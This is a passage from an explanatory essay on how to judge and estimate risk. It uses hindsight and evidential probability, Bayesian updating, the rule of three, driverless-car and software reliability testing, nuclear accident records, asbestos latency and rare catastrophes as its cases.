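| Full hindsight, including the men's fates | 100% | 0% |

Full hindsight is the least useful of these for assessing risk, because it only lists who died. It gives ten men a risk of 100 per cent and ninety a risk of zero, although they all breathed the same air. If only six men had happened to die, it would show a lower total risk from the same dust. The investigator needs the list to work out which families lost someone, but that is a question about harm.

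We should judge the foreman who gave the men their work by the evidence available at the time, because he can't have been careless for ignoring a figure that nobody could have given him. But if we also use that evidence to measure how dangerous the work was, we get the odd result that the same work became a hundred times riskier when the studies came out, although the dust hadn't changed.

Johnson discusses a real case with the same structure. In 1883, a doctor named Pierce killed a patient by keeping her in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days. Kerosene had been in use for about thirty years, and its toxicity was common knowledge. Johnson asks what we should say if Pierce had done this in 1853. In a physical sense, the probability of harm would have been the same, since kerosene and human bodies had the same properties. In an evidential sense, it would have been lower, because little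 that anyone knew then pointed to the danger. Johnson argues that criminal liability should depend on the evidential probability. He thinks it makes no more sense to hold people responsible for causal mechanisms that nobody has discovered than for physical facts they don't know about.

This is a good argument about blame, but we can't use it to measure a hazard. We also want to say that people in the past underestimated the danger of asbestos. If we use only the evidence of the time, the careful reader who said 1 in 1,000 made no mistake. We need later knowledge to say that the figure was a hundred times too low, or to compare the men's work with other jobs. An assessment of the work in hindsight should therefore use later knowledge of the hazard and leave out what happened to each man. A judgement of the people who ordered the work should use the evidence of the time. An investigator who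 reports only one of these figures should say which it is. Otherwise, readers may blame the foreman for a danger that the evidence of the time didn't show, or think the dust was safer than it was.

Walter's death can still count as evidence about the dust when his fate is left out. If the only study were of his own yard, where ten of a hundred men died, the estimated risk would be 10 per cent. Without Walter, it would be nine in ninety-nine, or 9.1 per cent. The difference is small here but would be large in a yard with three workers.

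The official can treat the robots in the same way. Her estimate of 1 per cent included a 10 per cent probability that this model had a flaw. If engineers find the flaw in December, January's risk in light of that finding was 5.5 per cent for both fleets. If they rule it out, the risk was 0.5 per cent for both, even though one of Alder's robots hit somebody.

### Whose evidence, and how much of it?

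The evidence available at the time also varies from person to person, since a company doctor may have read reports that the foreman never saw. Johnson would judge risk by what the person who acted actually knew. He finds this rule in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has shaped the criminal law of many American states. The rule also explains how courts treat police searches. The smell of patchouli oil in a car helps justify a search only if the officer knows that drug traffickers use the oil to hide the smell of marijuana.

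Johnson's rule has the awkward implication that a foreman at the shipyard who avoids reading about dust imposes less risk than if he had read the reports, because he has less evidence of danger.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek deals with this problem in *Imposing Risk* (2017). As Kenneth Simons explains in a review for the legal journal Jotwell, Oberdiek thinks people have a moral duty to take reasonable care to find out relevant facts before they act. The risk they impose depends on the evidence a reasonable person would have had, so the foreman can't reduce it by staying ignorant.

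Johnson objects to standards of this kind because people have different experiences, and it is unclear what a reasonable person knows about, say, an unusual breed of dog. This difficulty is serious for an ordinary dog owner but less serious for a shipyard, because we can determine what a search of the medical literature would have found in a given year.

Even then, someone has to decide which warnings to take seriously, and Hansson argues that this decision involves values as well as facts. He imagines that he has carefully checked a revolver and found it empty, so he might say he knows it is unloaded. But if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse and talk about probabilities instead. His evidence hasn't changed, but a mistake would now kill him. Hansson thinks people can't keep every possibility in mind, so they have to treat many uncertain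 things as settled, and what they can safely treat as settled depends on the stakes.

In Hansson's view, decision-makers can't ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of scientific proof. With a hundred lives at stake, the few suspicious cases belong in the evidence of the time, even if no textbook mentioned them, so the foreman can't simply say that the dust was harmless as far as anyone knew. But the stakes don't change the probability, given those cases, that the dust was deadly. It was still 1 in 1,000, just as the revolver was no more likely to be loaded when it was pointed at Hansson's head.

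### Chance before and after the event

Judging risk by chance still requires choosing a time. Chance doesn't depend on what anyone knows, but it changes over time, as it does for Lewis's walker in the labyrinth. The chance that the dust killed Walter is 1 today and the chance that it killed Ray is 0, whatever those chances were on the day they started work. Full hindsight seems plausible partly because it is easy to state today's chance in the past tense. Lewis points out that when people don't mention a time, they usually mean the chance at the start of the period in question. "Walter's chance of dying from the dust" would then normally mean his chance on his first day.

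Lewis also explains how chance is related to information:

P(A) = C(A | HT)

P(A) is the chance of an event A at a particular moment. H is the complete history of the world up to that moment, T is a complete theory of how chances depend on history, and C is any reasonable set of initial beliefs. So the chance of A is how strongly you could reasonably expect A if you knew everything that had happened so far and how chances depend on it, but had no information about how later chance events turned out. On Walter's first day, H doesn't include his death, but it does include every detail of his lungs, however hard to discover.

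The details of a situation can settle its outcome in advance. Johnson describes a Pennsylvania case in which a man called Malone put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at a friend and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed his friend. The court put the probability of this at 60 per cent or more. Johnson notes that there were three separate acts, with probabilities of 20, 25 and about 33 per cent. But the bullet was in the third chamber. Someone who knew this would have said that the first two pulls were practically certain not to fire the gun and that the third was practically certain to. We get the 20 per cent figure, which explains why the first pull was already outrageous, only if we leave out where the bullet was.

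If determinism is true, every event is like this, and Walter's chance of dying from the dust was 1 from the start, just as Alder's chance of a collision would have been. Risk again depends only on whether the harm will happen, this time without any hindsight. Johnson accepts determinism for everything larger than the microscopic. He discusses a California case in which two dogs killed a neighbour, and says that because the attack happened, conditions just beforehand, including those in the dogs' brains, must have made it inevitable.

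Philosophers disagree about whether determinism rules out chances other than 0 and 1. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* lists Elliott Sober and Michael Strevens among those who think it doesn't, and Karl Popper and Lewis among those who think it does. The investigator doesn't have to settle this, because the 10 per cent figure is relative to the type of dust, how much of it there was and how long the men breathed it. It would still be correct relative to those facts even if the state of Walter's cells had made his death inevitable.

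### The same work under different descriptions

Walter also smoked, and he worked mostly on the open deck. Suppose later studies find that the dust killed 20 per cent of the insulation workers who smoked and 4 per cent of those who worked outdoors, but that nobody has studied smokers who worked outdoors. Then 10, 20 and 4 per cent are all accurate figures for groups that Walter belonged to. This is the reference class problem, which arises because a frequency always describes some class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes.

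In 1995, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry asked whether exposing someone to a risk could itself be a form of harm. Handfield and Pisciotta explain in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that he distinguished epistemic risk, which depends on evidence, from objective risk, which doesn't. Suppose the evidence gives an action a 25 per cent probability of causing harm, but the objective probability is zero. Perry thinks we would say that it was reasonable to believe there was a risk, but that there wasn't one. So if risk is a kind of harm, it must be objective risk.

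But if objective risk is a frequency, it depends on how we classify the action. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette and the gun doesn't go off. One in six trigger pulls in the game fires a bullet, but if determinism is true, no pull made in exactly the same physical conditions as this one does. Perry thinks there is no uniquely correct class. People generally choose the narrowest class for which they know the frequency reasonably well, so new research can change the risk figure.

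Handfield and Pisciotta find this odd if risk is meant to be a harm, because whether someone suffered a harm shouldn't depend on how much we know. To judge conduct, they follow Perry in using epistemic risk. Under the law of negligence, people aren't to blame for an accident that was unforeseeable on the evidence of the time, but they may be to blame for a later accident of the same type once the danger is known. When an investigator measures a hazard in retrospect, it isn't a serious problem that the figure depends on what we know. The investigator can report 10 per cent for insulation workers in general, and a more specific figure for smokers who worked outdoors once someone has studied them.

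Oberdiek thinks the reference class problem makes purely objective accounts of risk impractical, and proposes a moral rule for choosing how to describe a risk. People who impose a risk must describe it in the gravest way, so that they can justify it to those who might suffer. In his example, proper respect for coal miners in West Virginia requires considering the risks they face in the mines, not the lower risks faced by everyone who lives in coal country. Simons asks whether we should also consider the higher risks faced by inattentive miners, or by miners who were already ill.

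In Walter's case, the rule favours 20 per cent over 4. Taken further, it would favour an even narrower class, such as men whose lungs react especially badly to the dust. Oberdiek can reply that nobody had the evidence to identify those men when they started work. His rule may well be good for deciding what precautions to take, but it would be a poor way to estimate the danger to the whole yard. If we gave all hundred men the smokers' figure of 20 per cent, we would expect twenty deaths when we should expect ten.

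In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) concludes that any figure people can usefully consider when deciding whether to impose a risk will probably not be tailored to their situation. The investigator's 10 per cent isn't tailored to Walter either, because it describes all men who breathed as much dust as he did. She could narrow the class by adding his age, his smoking and his place on the deck. But if she narrowed it until only Walter was left, the frequency would be 100 per cent because he died.

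## How far should a record of harm change a risk estimate?

The 10 per cent figure for the shipyard came from studies that followed many men for decades. The official who licenses delivery robots has a record of only one collision in two fleet-years. The collision is evidence about both fleets, but how far it should change her estimate of 1 in 100 depends on how sure she was of that estimate in January and how much the robots have driven since.

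### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. Take the probability that a hypothesis is true, multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divide by how probable the evidence was overall. In symbols:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in.

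In January, the official put the probability that the robots had a flaw at 10 per cent. A fleet's yearly chance of injuring someone was 5.5 per cent with the flaw and 0.5 per cent without it, so the overall probability of an injury was 1 per cent. After Alder's collision, the probability of the flaw rises to 0.1 × 0.055 / 0.01 = 55 per cent. Her estimate of each fleet's chance of injuring someone next year rises to 0.55 × 5.5% + 0.45 × 0.5% = 3.25 per cent. Birch's year without an injury lowers that estimate only slightly, to about 3.2 per cent.

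If neither fleet had injured anyone, her estimate would have fallen from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent. She would have learned little from a year without injuries because she expected one whether or not the robots had the flaw, but an injury was eleven times as likely with the flaw as without it.

A bad outcome should not change a risk estimate if the risk is already known with certainty. If you know that a die is fair and it lands on six, the chance of a six on the next throw is still 1 in 6. The prior probability that the die is fair was 1, and Bayes' rule leaves it at 1 however the die lands.

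A single failure can change a risk estimate considerably when little else is known about the system. Suppose an engineer knows so little about a new machine that she considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. Before the first run, she should put the probability of failure at 1/2. If the machine fails, she should raise it to 2/3 for the next run. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the same reasoning to software development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in a row, the ninth product still has a 1 in 10 chance of not being reliable enough.

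### The weight of the record

Most systems fall somewhere between the die and the untested machine. For harms that occur at some rate per hour, mile or year of use, statisticians often use the gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that harms happen independently of one another, at an unknown but constant average rate λ. The probability of seeing x harms in t units of use is then proportional to λˣe^(−λt). The prior for λ is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the two:

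λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) × λˣe^(−λt) = λ^(a+x−1)e^(−(b+t)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, and updating only requires adding the new harms, x, to a and the new use, t, to b. The expected rate changes from a/b to (a + x)/(b + t).

Suppose an assessor chooses a = 2 and b = 1,000 units of use. She expects 0.002 harms per unit, and she is about as sure of this as if she had seen two harms in 1,000 units. She then observes the system for 500 units. If it harms nobody, her estimate falls to 2/1,500 = 0.00133. If it causes three harms, her estimate rises to 5/1,500 = 0.00333. Using the record alone, she would have estimated 0 in the first case and 0.006 in the second.

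We can rewrite her new estimate as a weighted average of the rate in the record and the rate she expected beforehand:

new estimate = Z × (x/t) + (1 − Z) × (a/b), where Z = t/(b + t)

Here Z is 500/1,500, or one third. With three harms, the estimate is a third of 0.006 plus two thirds of 0.002, which is 0.00333 again. An assessor who also expected 0.002 but was much surer of it, almost as sure as she would be with the die, might have chosen a = 200 and b = 100,000. Her Z would be 0.5 per cent, and the same three harms would raise her estimate to only 0.00202.

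Insurers do something similar when they set a premium for a client with a claims history. They start with the average claim rate for similar firms and give the client's own losses a weight, which actuaries call credibility and often calculate with a formula of the same form as Z. If b is 200 van-years for courier firms, a firm that ran ten vans for a year has a credibility of 10/210. If its claims were at twice the average rate, the insurer raises its estimate by about 5 per cent. For a firm with the same claim rate that ran a thousand vans for a year, the increase is 83 per cent. The insurer can work out b from how much courier firms differ from one another. If they are all about equally careful, b is large, and one firm's bad year is probably due to chance.

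Nobody can calculate b in this way for the first system of its kind, because there are no similar systems to compare it with. Two competent assessors may then reach different estimates from the same record without either making an arithmetic mistake. They can only argue about their priors, or wait until t is so large that the priors hardly matter.

### The rule of three

One way to avoid the argument about priors is to ask only which failure rates a clean record makes implausible. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance, we solve:

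(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound p on the failure probability is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", the official would need roughly 300 fleet-years without an injury to show that a fleet's yearly chance of injury is no higher than 1 in 100, but Birch has given her only one fleet-year.

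The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers.

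RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the 275 million miles as what it would take "to prove with 95% confidence" that a car is this safe. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this means that a car any worse than the benchmark would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. That is different from a 95 per cent probability that the car is safe enough. To calculate that probability, we also need a prior, which is how likely we considered each death rate beforehand. The probability is 95 per cent if we considered all death rates equally likely, but nobody thinks a death every mile is as plausible as a death every 100 million miles.

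A car can also be good enough and still fail this test. One exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20 per cent, without requiring that no one die. This would mean observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

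In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the required distance in 14 years. He is right about the arithmetic, and fleets have grown since 2016. But Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could demonstrate safety before selling its cars. Putting 100,000 cars on public roads to collect the evidence would expose the public to the risk before safety had been demonstrated.

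Jones was replying to Lorenzo Strigini, who accepted the RAND calculation but thought it left out too much. Nobody develops a car without taking precautions, so there are always some grounds for confidence before it is driven. Strigini would rather ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. He and his colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who says only that she is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves her least confident after the test. She still has to justify the 80 per cent, but her final confidence doesn't depend on a favourable choice among those priors.

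All these calculations assume that past and future use are alike. When a car moves to new conditions, its old record becomes much weaker evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones, even though the new conditions are easier.

The record must also distinguish between kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. If a log lists only "four failures", a reader can't tell whether the car failed to brake for four dangers or for none. They found that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

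### Software that must almost never fail

Some software has to be much more reliable than a car. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

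Running many copies of a system at once shortens a test, but can still leave it too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a test that ended at the first failure would last 1.14 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

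Bayesian methods don't avoid the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a program that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and that has run for 1,000 hours in tests. In one of their examples, an assessor who concludes that the program meets this requirement must have started with a 46 per cent probability that it would run for a million hours, which the test raised only to 50. In another, her prior carries as much weight as about 332,000 hours of use, so the weight given to the test (Z) is only 0.3 per cent, and she must have started at 49.9 per cent. In both examples, nearly all her confidence that the program will last a million hours comes from what she believed before the test.

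Testers usually fix the faults they find, which makes the program more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing continues. For one military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini report that the average time between failures reached 289 units after 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Almost twelve times the testing gave less than four times the reliability. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so running time from before the fix is weaker evidence about the current program.

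In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever proposed a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, beyond which nobody can demonstrate reliability, though readers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible since the 1990s. But after a billion simulated hours, the main doubt shifts from the sample size to whether the simulator resembles real use and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

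Calculating a system's failure rate by assuming that its programs fail independently can make the rate look too low. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that both will rarely fail together. But in experiments with programs written by different teams, reliability improved much less than independence would imply, because some inputs are hard for everybody and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

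### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

The nuclear industry estimates the risk of accidents through probabilistic risk assessment, and its record is now long enough to compare with those estimates. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the figures. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year. It assumed that each of a reactor's three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01. This is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. But in 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan.

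Later assessments were more sophisticated. Their typical range for core damage in light water reactors, the most common type, was between 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years and 1 in 100,000, according to Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Some claimed rates for new reactors are much lower. The French company Areva calculated 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR, and officials of India's nuclear power corporation gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

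By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 1.5 accidents in that time. How many there were depends on what counts. Sornette and colleagues include only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju adds three accidents in which part of a core melted, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, and he counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. If accidents are independent, the choice has a large effect on how badly the prediction of 1 in 10,000 fares:

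| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate, in reactor-years | Probability of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,082 | 20% |
| The same, plus Saint-Laurent (twice) and Greifswald | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 0.5% |
| The same, with Fukushima counted as three | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 0.02% |

Three accidents could easily be bad luck, and Sornette and colleagues warn that conclusions from such small numbers are unreliable. Six would be hard to explain as bad luck. The partial meltdowns should be counted because the models predict damage to the core, whether or not radiation escapes.

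Raju counts Fukushima as three meltdowns because each of its reactors also contributed to the total of reactor-years. This count is reasonable for calculating an average rate per reactor. But the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence against the prediction. The 0.02 per cent in the table is therefore too low.

Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, note that no authoritative public record of nuclear accidents exists, so they had to reconstruct one from the literature. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, use a list of ten core meltdowns, counting Fukushima as one. Four of the ten happened between 1959 and 1967, some of them at experimental reactors. An estimate that includes accidents at experimental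 reactors should also include the years such reactors ran without an accident.

Kaiser (2012), in *Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants*, estimates 21 severe accidents per 100,000 reactor-years and finds this compatible with a risk assessment for a typical German reactor. But his 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 62, so a wide range of predictions would have been compatible. Because severe accidents are rare, Sornette and colleagues studied 99 nuclear events that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. They concluded that events costing over a billion dollars happen about a hundred times as often as the models predicted.

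The record is harder to reconcile with the makers' figures. If the true rate were Areva's 1 in 1.4 million, the chance of even one accident by 2012 would have been about 1 per cent. Raju puts the probability that Areva's figure is right at about 5 in 10²⁴, or 3 in 10¹⁶ if reactors have become safer over time. However, none of the accidents involved an EPR, and his second calculation assumes that safety has improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors. The observed accident rate is more than 700 times Areva's figure, so this assumption nearly rules the figure out in advance.

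The accident record gives us good reason to distrust figures like Areva's, because past accidents often followed paths that analysts had left out or thought negligible, such as a wave that floods a dozen generators at once. A new design may well remove the known paths. But to believe in a rate of 1 in 1.4 million, we would also have to be almost certain that the analysts haven't missed another, and a calculation based on their own list of paths can't show that.

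### Should old reactors count?

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use the gamma-Poisson formula to combine the models with the record. Their prior, from a 1990 American risk assessment, is a = 1 and b = 10,000, or one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. The record adds ten meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years. Z, the weight given to the record, is therefore about 0.6, and the new estimate is roughly one meltdown in 2,300 reactor-years.

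This treats a reactor-year in 1965 as equal to one in 2010, although designs, training and regulation have changed a great deal. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque therefore also tried a model in which the accident rate falls steadily over time, and another that gives recent years more weight. The three approaches disagree about how far Fukushima should have changed the estimate. The first row leaves out the prior:

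| Treatment of older reactor-years | Estimated rate before Fukushima | Estimated rate after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The rate falls steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years count more | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 |

Fukushima raises the estimate by 8 per cent, triples it, or multiplies it by more than forty, depending on the model. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the model that gives the largest increase, but its final estimate of 1 meltdown in 510 per reactor per year is hard to believe. With 433 reactors in operation, that rate would mean almost one meltdown a year. Between 1990 and 2011 the world had more than 400 reactors, and Fukushima was the only accident on their list.

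Counting all years equally overstates the current risk if reactors have become safer. The evidence that they have is mixed. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that the accident rate dropped substantially after Chernobyl and has stayed roughly constant since. Sornette and colleagues also found a fall, of about 70 per cent, but no change in how likely an event was to become severe once it had started. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, depending on which database they used. The fall after Chernobyl seems real enough to justify giving the earliest decades less weight, but not ignoring them.

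How much Fukushima should change the estimate for other reactors also depends on why the accident happened. If the cause was specific to that site, operators elsewhere can learn little from it about their own plants. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that it wasn't. Evidence of waves higher than ten metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, but neither the plant's operator nor the Japanese regulator acted on it. They think other plants are probably in hazardous places under equally weak regulators. Inspectors can check this directly by comparing each plant's defences with what geologists now know about its site. Their findings could justify raising the estimate for some reactors and lowering it for others, which a worldwide count of meltdowns can't do.

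## When does a clean record say little about the risk?

The oldest of the reactors that melted down at Fukushima had run for about forty years without core damage before the tsunami hit. Under Bayes' rule, a clean record is strong evidence against a danger only if that danger would probably have caused an accident by then. A tsunami that large comes only once in several centuries, so a dangerous site and a safe one would probably both have had clean records in 2010.

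### Asbestos and the diseases that take decades

Manufacturers have used asbestos, a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn, in insulation, brake linings and textiles. Mining of the most common type began in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the warnings back to Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors. In 1898 she reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs, and that under a microscope its particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass.

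A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a man of 33 with diseased lungs who had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked there, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now made considerable efforts to control the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Nobody checked the patient's story or examined the workers still at his factory, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. In the same year a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

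Merewether and Price (1930), a medical inspector and a factory inspector, carried out the first proper health study of asbestos workers. According to Gee and Greenberg, the inspectors examined 363 workers for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. A quarter had it, including 66 per cent of those with at least twenty years in the job, but nobody with less than four. The true figures were probably higher, since the study left out people who had already quit because they were ill. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

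The cancers took longer to recognise. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that people who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress his results. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They reconstructed the histories of 47 patients and found that 45 had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough. On average, mesothelioma appeared about 40 years after the first exposure, compared with 20 to 25 years for lung cancer.

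France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005. In the mid-1990s, British officials estimated that asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year, and the number was still rising. A 1999 forecast predicted about 250,000 mesothelioma cases in the European Union over the following 35 years, a period that has not yet ended. One Dutch estimate suggests that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

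To see what a delay of this length does to a record, suppose an inspector in 1950 visits a new shipyard with a hundred insulation workers. She thinks there is a 20 per cent probability that the dust will eventually give one man in ten mesothelioma. By 1960 nobody has it. If the disease takes at least twenty years to appear, ten years without a case were certain whether the dust is deadly or harmless. Bayes' rule then gives:

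new probability = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

She should still put it at 20 per cent. A bigger shipyard with ten thousand men would have had 100,000 man-years of work without a case by 1960, but that wouldn't be a reason to lower her estimate, because no case could have appeared in any of those years.

By 1980 a clean record would be evidence that the dust is not deadly. Suppose half of the cases should have appeared by then, so that each man had a 5 per cent chance of falling ill if the dust was deadly. The chance that all hundred stayed well would then be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, and her probability that the dust is deadly should drop from 20 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. In real diseases the delay varies more. *Protecting the Workers*, a history of Britain's asbestos industry and the state's Medical Board from the 1930s to the 1960s, notes that the delay for the cancers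 ranged from a few years to decades, so ten clean years are slight evidence of safety.

But the shipyard has probably changed in the meantime. If men start dying in 1980, the managers can say the deaths come from conditions in 1950 and the new ventilation has solved the problem. Nobody can show they are wrong for another few decades, by which time the ventilation will have improved again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They think it may explain why researchers who had studied the Rochdale workers suggested in 1964 that the dangers to life there might be gone.

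Latency is a poor excuse for what happened before 1930, though, because asbestosis could develop in under five years in the dustiest factories, and inspectors had reported damaged lungs since 1898. The record looked clean only because nobody had counted the sick and the dead. Controlling the dust to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers, even if nobody had known about them.

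### A million deaths, once in ten thousand years

A harm may also be missing from the record because it is rare. Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 a year, but the chance of a decade without any deaths is 0.9999¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent.

Compare this with a badly designed ladder that also kills about 100 people a year. After ten years, the ladder has killed about a thousand people, while the other hazard has almost certainly killed nobody. A government that went by the record would spend its whole safety budget on ladders. But if the country had a thousand independent hazards of the rare kind, it should expect one of them to kill a million people in any given decade, even though nearly all of them would still have clean records afterwards.

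The clean decade is also nearly useless for estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. An adviser who considers 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally likely should, after ten clean years, lower her probability for the higher figure only from 50 to 49.98 per cent. By the rule of three, she would need 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

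She therefore has to rely on somebody's analysis of how the catastrophe could happen, and that analysis may be wrong. Suppose that experts calculate a yearly chance of 1 in a billion, and she is 99 per cent confident that their reasoning is sound. If it isn't, she would put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Her overall estimate is:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. They could also have overestimated the risk, but a chance of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion, which is tiny compared with how much it could rise.

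The adviser's 1 per cent and 1 in 10,000 are guesses, but past predictions give some idea of how wrong risk analyses can be. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares several predictions with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The actual rate was four times as high, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Of those accidents, only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that the analysts already knew about. Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments, and Chernobyl began with operators' errors that no existing risk analysis covered. In the early years of the Soviet Union's Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the total risk of losing a rocket was about ten times the risk from known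 causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times.

Factors of three to ten are much smaller than a thousand, but these machines failed often enough for engineers to discover what they had overlooked. People who analyse a catastrophe that has never happened have no such failures to learn from.

### Twenty-four safe flights

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters.

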